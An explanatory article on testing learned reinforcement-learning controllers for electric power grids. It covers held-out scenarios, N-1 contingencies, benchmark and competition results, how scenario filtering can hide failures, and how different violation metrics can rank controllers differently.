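# Testing learned controllers on held-out operating scenarios, and what such tests show about rare constraint violations

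## Learned controllers, operating limits and safety tests

A learned controller is a control policy, usually a neural network, that engineers train on data or in simulation instead of writing its rules by hand. It takes the observed state of a system as input and returns an action. On an electric power grid, the state might include the demand in each district and the flow on each line, and the action might raise one generator's output and lower another's. Learned controllers are appealing partly because a trained network returns an answer almost at once, while some grid problems, such as finding the best way to switch lines in and out, have too many combinations for conventional solvers to work through.

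Nobody should connect a learned controller to real equipment without evidence that it keeps the equipment within its limits. This evidence usually comes from simulation, where testers run the controller on held-out scenarios and count how often constraint violations occur. An operating scenario consists of a starting state, the course of demand over time, and any equipment failures along the way. It is held out if the developers kept it out of training and use it only for testing. A constraint violation is a moment at which some quantity exceeds a physical or operating limit, such as the rating of a line. These tests are less informative about rare cases, meaning scenarios or outcomes so infrequent that a test set of the size in use will probably contain few or none.

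### Training a controller to run a grid

Reinforcement learning, a common way to train these controllers, works by trial and error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the training loop. At time step $t$, the controller receives the state $s_t$ and outputs an action $a_t$. The environment, which in grid research is nearly always a simulator, returns a numerical reward $r_t$ and moves to the next state $s_{t+1}$. The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that links states to actions. The return is the sum of rewards over a run, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for a little less. Training adjusts the neural network's weights to increase the expected return. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind several results below, does this by raising the probability of actions that turned out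 better than expected, while limiting how far the policy can shift in a single update.

Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, turned a grid operator's job into a task of this kind, with help from the French, German and British transmission operators RTE, 50Hertz and National Grid ESO. The controller has to keep a simulated transmission grid running for a month in five-minute steps, which comes to more than 8,000 decisions. At each step it receives the output of every generator, the demand at every load, and the status and capacity of every line. It can act in two ways. One is switching: disconnecting or reconnecting a line, or moving a component to a different connection point inside a substation, which reroutes power at almost no cost. On the larger grids a single substation can have over 65,000 possible configurations. The other is redispatch, which changes what the generators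 produce and costs real money. The reward at each step is a weighted sum,

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{survive}} + \beta R_{\text{overload}} + \eta R_{\text{cost}}$$

where the first term pays for keeping the grid up, the second grows with the spare capacity on the lines and turns negative when they carry too much, and the third charges for redispatch and lost energy.

That sum penalizes an overload but does not forbid it, so a controller that maximizes the sum will allow an overload whenever the resulting gain in the other two terms exceeds the penalty.

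The trial and error has to happen in a simulator because exploration involves random actions, which Yu and colleagues note could cause serious accidents on a real grid. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) found real-world training mainly in low-risk settings such as building energy management. A grid controller therefore typically learns from whatever situations its simulator can produce, and is then tested in a simulator too.

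### The limits on a grid

A grid must stay within several kinds of limit at once, and these can be breached in different ways. Commonwealth Associates' *Overview of the North American Electric Power System and Its Reliability Organizations* explains them clearly, reproducing a chapter of the official US-Canada report on the August 2003 blackout.

Thermal ratings cap the power that a line or transformer may carry. Current heats the conductor, which makes the metal expand and an overhead line sag. If the line gets too close to a tree, it short-circuits. Lines usually have one rating for normal conditions and a higher one for emergencies, since a conductor takes time to heat up.

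Voltage has to stay within a band. Voltage that is too low damages motors and makes electronics fail, and if it drops further, it can collapse uncontrollably across a region. Voltage that is too high overwhelms equipment insulation and causes dangerous arcs. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the rulebook for the EU's transmission operators, sets a band of 90% to 105% of the reference voltage for connection points between 300 and 400 kilovolts in continental Europe.

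Grid frequency rises when generation exceeds demand and falls when generation is too low. Big swings make generators vibrate in ways that can damage turbine blades, and a very low frequency triggers load shedding, in which automatic equipment cuts off blocks of customers to keep power on for the rest. The standard range in continental Europe is only 50 millihertz either side of the nominal 50 hertz.

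Reserve margins are different because a shortfall does no immediate harm. Reserve is generating capacity that operators keep available in case something fails. A grid short of reserve can run normally until the next generator trips, when there may be too little spare power to stop the frequency from falling. The European rules therefore treat a loss of more than 20% of reserve capacity as grounds for declaring an alert if it lasts over 30 minutes and there is no way to replace it.

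On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power completely. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the investigation page of ENTSO-E, the European association of transmission operators, attributes this to several interacting problems, including gaps in voltage control, that led to fast rises in voltage and a cascade of generators disconnecting. No earlier blackout in the continental European system had involved that sequence, so a test set drawn from the system's previous blackouts would have contained no example of it.

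### Load deviations, contingencies and N-1

Load deviations and contingencies are the events that matter most in what follows. A load deviation is a difference between electricity demand and its forecast or nominal value. Small deviations happen all the time, and large ones can cause trouble. The European rules require operators to report each year how often unexpected errors in load or generation forecasts worsened the state of the grid during an incident. A contingency is the sudden loss of a line, generator or other component.

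Grid operators follow the N-1 criterion, under which the grid must be able to lose any single component and still stay within its limits. They have to prepare for a loss in advance because a cascade can develop faster than people can respond. Electricity spreads over every available path in proportions set by physics, so when a line trips, its flow moves immediately to neighboring lines. If that pushes a neighbor past its limit and it trips too, the flow shifts again. In North America, the criterion is decades older than any learned controller. Utilities there founded NERC, which wrote their reliability standards, in 1968, after the 1965 Northeast blackout. At the time of the 2003 blackout, NERC's policy gave operators at most 30 minutes after a loss to return the grid to a condition where it could survive the next one.

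Considering only single losses is also more practical because there are far fewer cases to simulate. The largest grids in *RL2Grid* have 186 lines, so there are 186 ways to lose one line and 17,205 ways to lose two. Operators can simulate all the single losses repeatedly, and European rules require them to run through their list of contingencies at least every 15 minutes. That list can include some multiple failures with a common cause. A few areas in North America also plan for losing two components, for instance where two lines hang from the same towers and one lightning strike could take out both.

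A grid can have every line below its rating and still fail the N-1 criterion, because a single failure would overload it. The European rules call this the alert state and reserve the term emergency state for when the grid is actually outside its limits. A test that only records overloads as they occur will miss the alert state unless one of the critical components happens to fail during the test. In *RL2Grid*, a simulated opponent disconnects lines at random. Marchesini and colleagues consider this a shortcoming, and want future benchmarks to test every failure or search for those that most harm the particular controller.

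### Putting a limit into the objective

If a weighted reward lets a controller trade an overload for something else, the natural fix is to take safety out of the reward and give it an account of its own. The constrained Markov decision process does this. Alongside the reward $r$, each step produces a cost $c$, which is zero when the system respects the limit and positive when it does not. Training then looks for the policy that solves

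$$\text{maximize } \mathbb{E}[G] \text{ over } \pi, \text{ subject to } \mathbb{E}[C] \le d$$

where $G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1}$ is the return from a run of $T$ steps under the policy $\pi$, $C = c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} c_{T-1}$ is the total cost of the same run, and $d$ is the budget. In words: get the highest expected return available while keeping the expected total cost of a run at or below $d$.

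The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means that the constraint applies to an average over runs. Suppose each run is a day of 48 half-hour steps, every step with an overloaded line has a cost of 1, there is no discounting, and $d$ is 0.5. A controller that overloads a line for one half-hour every second day has an average cost of 0.5, which satisfies the constraint. A controller that causes no overloads for 99 days and then overloads a line for the whole of the hundredth also satisfies it, with an average of 0.48. By this measure the second controller is slightly safer, though most engineers would disagree.

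*PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated grid tasks for testing reinforcement learning, uses the budget $d$ for some limits and for others sets a stricter requirement that the probability of a positive cost be zero at every step. Setting $d$ to zero is mathematically equivalent, since costs are never negative and can only average zero if violations have probability zero. In practice, however, a training algorithm estimates that average from simulated runs, and a violation that never occurred in those runs adds nothing to the estimate.

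The usual training method also enforces the limit less strictly than the formula suggests. Lagrangian methods maximize the return minus a weight $\lambda$ times the amount by which the cost exceeds $d$, raising $\lambda$ while the cost is above $d$ and lowering it when the cost is below. Su and colleagues class this as an approach that encourages a controller to respect a limit but cannot guarantee that it will. On a small 14-substation grid, Marchesini and colleagues found that controllers trained this way had worse overloads than unconstrained ones, which they attributed to the difficulty of the constrained problem.

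Whether an average is good enough depends on the limit. The European frequency target is a yearly budget that allows up to 15,000 minutes outside the standard range, a little under 3% of the time. But Su and colleagues note that most grid limits have to hold at every instant, and a low average cost is the wrong requirement for those limits.

### The basic test

In the standard test, developers train the controller, freeze its weights so that they test the same controller they would use, simulate it on held-out scenarios, and record the violations. They generally record them as a violation rate, which is the number of violations divided by the number of opportunities for one. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026), for example, defines its overload rate as the percentage of time steps at which at least one line exceeds its thermal rating.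 Other studies count scenarios or contingencies, and this choice can change the rate a great deal.

Pan and colleagues tested a learned controller for a grid with 118 connection points and 54 generators. The controller decides which generators to run, and how hard, for each half hour of a day. They trained one version with plain PPO to minimize operating cost alone, and another with PPO-Lagrangian, which adds an adaptive penalty for overloaded lines and reserve shortfalls. They then tested both on ordinary held-out days and on two harder sets, one with line ratings cut to 85% of normal and one with demand raised by 15%.

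| Test conditions | Thermal overload rate, PPO | Thermal overload rate, PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out days | 36% | 6% |
| Line ratings cut to 85% | 49% | 16% |
| Demand raised by 15% | 41% | 9% |

Plain PPO also had a 7% rate of reserve shortfall on ordinary days. PPO-Lagrangian had no reserve shortfall under any of the three conditions, but running the grid with it cost £3.50 million a day, compared with £1.58 million for plain PPO and £4.34 million for the crude policy of leaving every generator on.

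These results are a useful comparison of the two training methods, which differ greatly in overloads. The 6% figure for overloads is clearly too high for a real grid, even without statistical analysis. The zero for reserve shortfalls is harder to interpret, though it is the kind of result a developer would most like to quote.

Learned controllers are often accompanied by a safety estimator and a runtime shield. A safety estimator is any model that predicts whether, or how badly, the system will violate a limit. A learned estimator that judges the current state and action during training is called a safety critic. A runtime shield checks each proposed action before the system carries it out and replaces it if it looks unsafe. The shield in Malik (2026), *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, simulates the action one step ahead. If any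 line would go above 98% of its limit, the shield rejects the action and does nothing instead. Doing nothing is usually harmless, but after an outage it may leave an overload in place. A tester has to report whether violations were counted for the controller alone or for the controller with its shield.

Pan and colleagues warn that strong results on their benchmark do not guarantee safe operation of a real grid. One reason is that the simulator is simpler than a real grid, but the test would be too small even with a perfect simulator. They trained each version five times from different random starting points and ran each resulting network through 10 to 50 episodes, depending on the task. An episode in this task is one day, so no network was tested on more than 50 days under any one set of conditions. A grid operates for decades, and the days that cause blackouts may come once in several years.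 The test probably included no such days, so it provides little evidence about how the controllers would handle them.

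## What makes a scenario held-out, and how test sets are built

Developers can truthfully call a scenario unseen if they never used it in training, even if it is almost identical to thousands they did use. Researchers use "unseen" for at least four kinds of test, and a good result means something different in each.

### Four meanings of "unseen"

In the most common test, the scenarios are new draws from the training distribution. A program generates days at random, and the developers train on some and test on others, so the two groups differ only by chance. A good result shows that the controller has not just memorized its training days, and it gives a fair estimate of average performance on the days the program produces. It gives no information about days the program cannot produce, and very little about days it rarely produces.

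A tester can also put the same grid under heavier stress, as Pan and colleagues did by lowering line ratings and raising demand. Success shows that the controller has some margin against that kind of stress. A controller that handles 15% more demand could still fail on a mild, sunny afternoon, when low demand and high solar output push voltages up.

A harder test removes a component that was always in service during training, so the controller's usual response may be wrong. Success shows that the controller can handle that outage, but it is weaker evidence about other outages because each one redirects power differently. Showing that the controller satisfies the N-1 criterion would require testing the loss of each component.

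The most demanding test moves the controller to a different grid. Success would suggest that it had learned something general about how power flows. Many learned controllers cannot be tested this way because their neural networks have a fixed number of inputs and outputs that match one grid.

A neural network can do well on new outages and badly on new grids. In *GENCO*, Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues (2026) built a network that solves power-flow equations. Given the demand and generation at each bus (a connection point on the grid), it calculates the voltages and line flows. It is a solver, not a controller, but the same question about unseen cases arises. They measured its errors by the power mismatch at each bus, which is zero in an exact solution. On the 118-bus grid it trained on, the mean mismatch was 0.27 megavolt-amperes (MVA) with everything in service, 0.45 with one component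 out and 0.58 with two out. A version trained only on the intact grid also performed well with components missing, while some competing networks got substantially worse. On an unfamiliar 57-bus grid, however, GENCO's mean mismatch was 49 MVA, about as large as the power at an average bus, and on a 500-bus grid it was 870 MVA.

### A 2019 test with 10,000 new episodes

One early study of voltage control tested its network on many new episodes, but their variety was limited. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network on a standard 14-bus test grid with 20 lines and transformers. The network chose new voltage settings for the five generators whenever a bus voltage fell outside 95% to 105% of its nominal value. In the training episodes, they varied every load at random between 80% and 120% of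 its normal level and disconnected one line. They then tested the network on 10,000 new episodes that also included outages, and described its performance as outstanding.

The training outages came from a list of only four lines. The paper gives no separate list for the test, so the new episodes presumably used the same four. That would mean roughly 2,500 test episodes for each line and none for the other 16 lines and transformers. The exact load levels were new but presumably within the training range.

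The test therefore used new draws from the training distribution. It is decent evidence that the network can correct voltages after any of those four outages, but it gives no evidence about other outages. To test unseen outages, Diao and colleagues could have trained on some lines and tested on others. With only 20 components, they could have covered every one.

### What a scenario generator can produce

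If the test scenarios are new draws, the test covers only the conditions that the generating program produces. Puech and colleagues criticize several public datasets for varying each load independently. OPFData, a widely used dataset, multiplies every load by its own random factor between 0.8 and 1.2, so high and low values tend to cancel out. On a grid with 11 loads, such as the 14-bus grid above, the chance that all of them exceed 115% of normal at once is one in $8^{11}$, or about one in 8.6 billion. On a real grid, a cold evening can raise all the loads together.

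The generator behind GENCO deals with this by calculating the load at bus $i$ and time $t$ as

$$\tilde{p}_{i,t} = p_i \cdot \text{ref}_t \cdot \epsilon_{i,t}$$

where $p_i$ is the normal load at that bus, $\text{ref}_t$ is a factor for the whole grid, and $\epsilon_{i,t}$ is a random local factor close to 1. The values of $\text{ref}_t$ come from real records, such as hourly demand in Texas in 2025. Loads therefore rise and fall together, with some local variation.

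Puech and colleagues also compared their synthetic data with measurements that the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec took every half hour during 2024. They used normalized Shannon entropy, which is close to 1 when a quantity is spread evenly over its possible range and close to 0 when it hardly varies. The synthetic data was about as diverse as the real data, except that reactive power demand was slightly less varied. This is reassuring about ordinary conditions. But entropy is calculated for each quantity separately, so two datasets could match even if dangerous combinations of high demand and low generation occurred in only one of them. A single year of real data will also contain few such combinations.

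### The L2RPN competitions

In 2019, the French transmission operator RTE launched Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions that has been the main public test of learned grid controllers. The organizers kept the test scenarios secret, which is a stronger safeguard than a promise not to train on them. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes each round.

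*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the competition round held for the NeurIPS 2020 machine-learning conference. Participants could train on hundreds of years of synthetic demand and generation. They submitted their code to a server, which ran it on a hidden validation set and reported how long the grid had survived in each scenario. The final ranking used a second hidden set of 24 week-long scenarios, two for each month of the year.

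The second set was necessary because people can tune a controller to scenarios they never see. Teams made more than 2,700 submissions during the validation phase and learned a little from each score about what worked on those particular weeks. One team that had done very well on the validation set lost 10 points on the final test. The other top teams finished in the same order as before, with similar scores.

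A controller scored 0 if it kept the grid running exactly as long as doing nothing would have, and 80 if it completed the week. The remaining 20 points were for reducing operating costs, and nobody won any of them. The competition had two tracks:

| | Robustness track | Adaptability track |
|---|---|---|
| What made it hard | An opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times | The share of renewable energy differed from the training data |
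| Best score | 59 | 51 |
| Second-best score | 47 | 49 |
| Weeks that no controller completed | 9 of 24 | 7 of 24 |

In the adaptability track, participants trained their controllers on grids with 10% to 30% renewable energy, and the organizers tested them at 17%, 22%, 27% and 32%. At least one controller completed every week at 17% and 22%. The seven weeks that no controller completed were all at 27% or 32%, although only the 32% weeks were outside the training range.

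The robustness track also allowed a comparison between controllers trained with and without sudden outages. An earlier 2020 round had used the same grid without an opponent. A controller from that round, which had never trained against sudden line losses, scored 58 on the earlier task and 19 once Marot and colleagues added the opponent. The robustness winner, which had trained with the opponent, scored 71 without it and 61 with it. If a controller has trained only on a grid without sudden outages, a good score on new scenarios from that grid is a poor guide to how it will handle such outages.

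These scores measured more than learning. Four of the top five teams in each track used reinforcement learning, but all of them simulated candidate actions before choosing one, much as a runtime shield does. The runner-up in the adaptability track used no learning and just simulated a list of 200 switching actions. Van der Sar and colleagues report that the second- and third-place controllers in the 2022 round also had no learned component.

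### Easy, medium and hard scenarios

A competition's test set has to separate good entries from bad ones. A random sample of ordinary days would do this poorly because most controllers would survive most of them. *Learning to Run a Power Network in a sustainable world* (Marot, 2020) describes how the organizers picked ten test scenarios for a small grid. In the two easy scenarios, the grid survived if the controller did nothing. In the six medium ones, doing nothing failed but the organizers' own simple controllers succeeded. In the two hard ones, those controllers failed too.

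This is a sensible way to rank controllers, but it makes the failure rate hard to interpret. A controller that failed only on the two hard scenarios would fail 20% of the test scenarios. If hard days like these came up once in 500 days on a real grid, and the controller handled all the others, its failure rate in use would be 0.2%. If they came up once in 20 days, it would be 5%. The test result is the same in both cases, so estimating the failure rate in real operation requires separate data on how common each type of day is.

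Marot explains that the organizers also adjusted the difficulty of the grid itself, mainly by setting line capacities that kept the task interesting but feasible. They checked feasibility with a group of simple controllers that could resolve 85% of overloads. The number of overloads in such a test therefore depends heavily on the line capacities its designers choose.

### RL2Grid and MARL2GRID-TR

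Two more recent benchmarks build on the same simulator. *RL2Grid*, by Marchesini and colleagues, measures survival, the fraction of an episode for which the grid stays up. Its main results are averages over the last 500 training episodes, so they describe performance on the same pool of scenarios the controller was still learning from. This is adequate for comparing training methods, especially as the differences are large. On the easiest version of the 14-substation task, PPO reached a survival of 0.74 on its own and 0.99 with a rule that takes no action when every line is below 95% of capacity. On the larger grids, no method for switching lines and substations got above 0.29.

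*MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) split the grid among several cooperating controllers and added a separate test on two years of data. On the 14-substation grid, the best method was MAPPO, a version of PPO for multiple controllers. It kept the grid running for about 84% of an episode in training and 79% on the test data, compared with 18% for doing nothing. The small drop from training to test suggests that what the controllers learned carried over to data they had not trained on.

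The test covered two years in five-minute steps, about 210,000 in all, but it contained no sudden outages. The 14-substation grid has no opponent and only planned maintenance, which the controllers know about in advance, so a test set ten times larger would have contained no sudden outages either.

The 118-substation grid does have an opponent. Marchesini and colleagues trained controllers to adjust generators there, using February data to expose them to difficult conditions. They again tested on two years of data, so the test included seasons missing from training. A single PPO controller survived for 67% of the time on average and MAPPO for 58%, compared with 29% for doing nothing. As in *RL2Grid*, the opponent does not try every outage, and the researchers again call for N-1 tests and evaluation on rare but critical contingencies.

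### How filtering removes the tail

Test designers also discard scenarios, often for good reasons, and these tend to be the most extreme ones. Diao and colleagues, for example, kept only starting conditions for which their simulator could find a power-flow solution.

GENCO's data generator rejects outages that would split the grid into disconnected parts. It also drops cases that its conventional solver cannot solve. Puech and colleagues report that the solver failed on about 0.3% of ordinary power-flow cases on the 118-bus grid, and on nearly 5% of the harder cases on a 24-bus grid, where it also had to find the cheapest safe generation plan. Leaving out split grids is reasonable for training a solver, since each part is a separate problem. It would be a serious omission when testing a controller, because a split can cut off customers. In *RL2Grid*, a split ends the episode and counts as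 a failure.

Chung, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenG2G*, filter more deliberately. Their simulator connects AI data centers to a local grid, and the controllers change how many requests the data centers process at once, which raises or lowers their power use and so helps to keep voltages within limits. The researchers generated random scenarios and ran each one twice, once with no control and once with a reference controller called OFO, which uses a model of how power use affects voltage. They admitted a scenario only if it met two conditions:

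- With no control, the total voltage violation was above a minimum size, so that there was a problem to solve.
- OFO removed at least 70% of that violation, so that the problem appeared solvable.

They then divided the admitted scenarios into separate training and test sets, with 50 test scenarios for each of three grids. OFO had the smallest average violation on all three. But the second condition admits only scenarios where OFO does fairly well, so the test sets exclude any scenario where OFO does badly and another controller does well. On the two larger grids, OFO's average violation was roughly half that of PPO, the learned controller, so the ranking there may well hold in a fairer test. On the smallest grid the gap was narrower (1.04 for OFO against 1.62 for PPO), and the condition could matter more. The description of the scenario library gives the number of scenarios admitted but not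 the number rejected, so readers cannot tell how large the effect might be.

PPO had its own advantage, because Chung and colleagues saved many versions of the network during training and reported the one that did best on the 50 test scenarios. Those scenarios were absent from training, but they were no longer fully held out because they had been used to choose the controller. Suppose that 20 saved versions each fail on 10% of all scenarios, independently of one another. In a test of 50 scenarios, each version has about a 3% chance of failing no more than once, so there is roughly a 50% chance that the best of the 20 will appear to have a failure rate of 2% or less. The real effect is smaller, because saved versions of one network share many of their failures. L2RPN has a second hidden set to catch this problem.

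Sometimes scenarios drop out of a test set because the simulator finds no solution for them. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) tested a Decision Transformer, a network that learns from records of past control and predicts the next action much as a language model predicts the next word. It adjusts 48 generators on a model of the grid in northeastern North America, with a runtime shield that hands control back to a conventional controller. To test for N-1 security, Shamseldein tripped the 20 lines with the largest flows and the 20 largest generators, one at a time. The simulator found a power-flow solution for all 20 generator trips but for only one of the 20 line trips.

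In all 21 solved cases, the grid's frequency stayed at 60 hertz. For line trips, the sweep's evidence of robustness is a single case. The solved cases are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the simulator balances generation and demand at every step, which keeps the frequency close to 60 hertz under any controller. Shamseldein attributes the 19 missing results to the solver and to a grid model known to be difficult, and suggests using a more robust solver. This may be right, but the paper also describes these cases as heading toward voltage collapse, which is a way real grids can fail after losing a heavily loaded line.

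### How a 5% failure rate becomes 0%

Filtering scenarios can change a test result a lot. Suppose a tester generates 1,000 scenarios, and a learned controller would fail on 50 of them. The tester keeps a scenario only if a reference controller can handle it.

| Type of scenario | Number | Learned controller fails on | Admitted to the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference controller succeeds | 940 | 0 | Yes |
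| Reference controller fails, but a solution exists | 40 | 30 | No |
| No solution exists | 20 | 20 | No |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 940 |

The learned controller passes all 940 remaining tests, so its measured failure rate falls from 5% to 0%. The filter removed every failure because the two controllers tend to fail in the same conditions, such as very hot evenings with a line out of service. A perfect filter would have removed only the 20 impossible scenarios and left 30 failures in 980, or 3.1%.

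Removing easy scenarios instead raises the measured failure rate of the same controller. If 740 of the 940 would have been fine without a controller, dropping only those would leave 50 failures in 260, or 19%.

### Why excluded cases need their own count

Someone who only wants to know which of two controllers is better can reasonably leave out two kinds of case, provided that the filter does not favor one controller. The first is a case where no available action can keep the grid within its limits. Every controller would fail it, so a test set full of such cases would make good and bad controllers look alike. The second is a case where the simulator fails rather than the controller. This can happen because the usual method for solving power-flow equations starts from a guess and improves it step by step, and it sometimes misses a solution that exists.

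Grid operators cannot ignore scenarios that end in a blackout whatever the controller does. If these make up 2% of the total, operators need to know, because the remedy might be a new line or more reserve capacity.

It is also difficult to show that a scenario is impossible, because usually the only evidence is that every method tried has failed. After the 2020 competition, Marot and colleagues reviewed the nine weeks in the robustness track that no controller had completed. They judged that four were hard but solvable by switching alone, three would also have required changes to generation, and two were nearly impossible without tools the competition did not provide, such as deliberately cutting off some customers. A filter that required at least one controller to succeed would have discarded all nine weeks, including the seven that seemed solvable.

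Even this careful review left some doubt. In one of the two "nearly impossible" weeks, the winning controller used 20 actions in four hours to get through an attack that no other entry survived, then failed after a later attack. The researchers say a human could most probably have handled the later one. That is hard to reconcile with calling the week nearly impossible, unless the human would have had tools that the controllers lacked.

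Some cases are impossible from the start, while others become impossible because of the controller's own actions. Three weeks in the adaptability track began with so many overloads that Marot and colleagues considered them infeasible, and they suggest filtering out such starts in the future. That is fair to the controllers, which had no chance to prevent the overloads. It would be wrong to filter out a run in which the simulator fails to find a solution after the controller has been running the grid for two days, since better decisions on the first day might have avoided the failure. Discarding every run that crashes the simulator would therefore remove some of the controller's worst mistakes from the test.

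The simplest remedy is to report how many cases were excluded and why, and to give the failure rate twice, assuming first that none of the excluded cases failed and then that all of them did. In the Decision Transformer sweep, none of the 21 solved cases had a frequency failure. If all 19 unsolved cases were failures, the rate would be 19 out of 40 contingencies, or 48%. The true rate could be anywhere between 0% and 48%, and a better solver would narrow the range.

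Reporting excluded cases can also help the method under test. Puech and colleagues used GENCO for state estimation, which means working out a grid's condition from incomplete and noisy measurements. They could compare it directly with the conventional method only where that method produced an answer. In the cases where the conventional method produced none, GENCO's error was only about 11% higher than in the rest.

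## What counts as a violation, and how violations are added up

Two people can run the same controller on the same scenarios and report very different violation rates, because each has to decide what counts as a violation and how to summarize thousands of time steps in a few figures that others can compare.

### Where the limit sits

In another of Pan and colleagues' tasks, learned controllers manage twelve batteries, solar inverters and flexible loads on a local 141-bus network. With an allowed voltage band of 94% to 106% of nominal, the best learned controllers had no violations on held-out days. They then narrowed the band to 96% to 104% and changed nothing else. The controllers took the same actions, but voltages were now outside the band in about 10% of half-hours. The original count of zero was correct, but it didn't show how close the voltages came to the limit.

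A test also needs a rule for small excesses. In *Power Setpoint Tracking for Large-Scale EV Charging*, Sajedi-Hosseini, Fujisawa and colleagues (2026) tested controllers that must share out charging power among electric vehicles without overloading the local transformers. In their main results, they count a day as overloaded only if the total excess is above 0.001 kilowatt-hours (kWh). Some tolerance is sensible because numerical solvers leave tiny errors, which would otherwise count as overloads even in a schedule that respects every limit.

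The total overload also depends on where power is measured. The simulator records the power that reaches the batteries, but the transformer carries slightly more because chargers lose some energy as heat. Recounting one controller's overloads on the transformer's side raised the total by about a seventh, from 1.86 to 2.13 kWh a day.

### The measures

Suppose a test has $N$ scenarios, each with $T$ steps of length $\Delta t$. Let $x_{i,t}$ be the constrained quantity, such as the flow on a line, at step $t$ of scenario $i$, and let $L$ be its upper limit. The excess is $e_{i,t} = \max(0,\, x_{i,t} - L)$, which is zero when the quantity is at or below the limit. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

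| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Share of time steps in violation | $\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i,t}\mathbf{1}[e_{i,t}>0]$ |
| Share of scenarios with any violation | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}[\max_t e_{i,t}>0]$ |
| Largest excess | $\max_{i,t} e_{i,t}$ |
| Excess integrated over time, for scenario $i$ | $E_i=\sum_t e_{i,t}\,\Delta t$ |
| Time survived, for scenario $i$ | $S_i=n_i\,\Delta t$, where $n_i$ is the number of steps completed before a collapse |
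| Safety margin, for scenario $i$ | $m_i=\min_t\,(L-x_{i,t})$ |
| Conditional value at risk | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}E_{(j)}$, where $k=\alpha N$ and $E_{(1)}\ge E_{(2)}\ge\dots$ |

The safety margin is most useful when there are no violations, because it distinguishes a controller that stays well below the limit from one that barely stays below it. A negative margin means the scenario contained a violation. Malik reports peak line loading, which gives the same information, expressed as a percentage of the limit.

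Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. With 100 scenarios and $\alpha$ = 5%, it is the average of the worst five outcomes. If $\alpha$ is 100%, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and if $\alpha$ covers only one scenario, it is the worst result in the test. The formula above applies CVaR to integrated excess, but it works for any cost function, and some training methods try to reduce CVaR directly.

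A grid has many lines, so a tester also has to say how to combine overloads on different lines. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* trains its controller on the fraction of lines that are overloaded, but the overload rate in its tests is the fraction of time steps with at least one overloaded line. On a grid with 186 lines, a controller that always had exactly one line overloaded would score about 0.5% on the training measure and 100% on the test measure.

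### Two controllers over 100 days

Suppose two controllers run a grid for the same 100 simulated days, in half-hour steps, and only one line ever comes near its rating of 100 megawatts (MW).

Controller A runs this line close to its rating. On 60 days the flow peaks at 99 MW, and on the other 40 it stays at 101 MW for two hours. Controller B keeps the peak flow to 90 MW on 99 of the days. On the remaining day it lets the flow run at 140 MW from 10 a.m. until noon, when the line trips and the grid collapses.

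| Measure | Controller A | Controller B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time steps in violation | 3.3% | 0.08% | B |
| Share of scenarios with any violation | 40% | 1% | B |
| Median safety margin | 1 MW | 10 MW | B |
| Mean integrated excess | 0.8 MWh | 0.8 MWh | Tie |
| Largest excess | 1 MW | 40 MW | A |
| CVaR of integrated excess, worst 5% | 2 MWh | 16 MWh | A |
| Mean time survived | 24 hours | 23.9 hours | A |

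The share of scenarios with a violation is 40 times higher for A than for B, but B's largest excess is 40 times A's. Their mean integrated excess is the same, so the two controllers count as equally safe under a constraint on that average.

Most operators would choose A, because B caused a blackout and A's overloads are only 1% of the rating. Engineers could probably remove those overloads by giving the controller a rating of 98 MW for the line. Mean time survived favors A by only 0.5%, so a reader who saw just that figure could easily miss the blackout.

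The CVaR result depends on the choice of $\alpha$. For the worst 1% of days, CVaR is 2 MWh for A and 80 MWh for B, but for the worst 40% it is 2 MWh for both. B's CVaR also comes entirely from one day, which is weak evidence of how often such days occur, so it needs a confidence limit.

### Misleading rankings in published tests

Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues tested several controllers on the same 100 days in a simulated district with 600 charging ports. Two were simple rules. One charges every vehicle as fast as possible, and the other, Round-Robin, charges a few vehicles at a time in turn. Charging as fast as possible overloaded a transformer on 76 days and Round-Robin on 77, so the two are almost identical by share of days. But charging as fast as possible produced 11% more overload energy, and its largest excess was 41.5 kilowatts (kW), compared with 34.2 kW for Round-Robin.

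A controller can also have few violations because it delivers little energy, so violation figures are hard to interpret without the amount delivered. One of the learned controllers used constrained policy optimization, a training method designed to keep every update within the limits. In a smaller test with a single transformer, five trained versions of this controller had no overloads over 100 days each, but they delivered only 12 kWh a day. TC-CPL, the researchers' own learned controller, delivered about ten times as much, with overloads on 0.6% of days. In the 600-port district, the constrained controller occasionally overloaded transformers, and its overload energy per unit of charge delivered was about 20 times that of TC-CPL. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues attribute the weak service to their configuration, not to the training method.

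Collapses cause a different problem because a simulation usually stops when the grid fails. In the *LLM-Guided* study's test on a 36-bus grid, a controller trained with physics-based rules had the lowest overload rate, 0.45% of time steps, but also the shortest average survival time, 514 steps. The study's own controller, trained with suggestions from a language model, had an overload rate of 0.82% but survived for 1,028 steps. The overload rate covers only the steps before a collapse, so a grid that fails in the morning adds no violations during the evening peak. Counting every step after a collapse as a violation would fix this.

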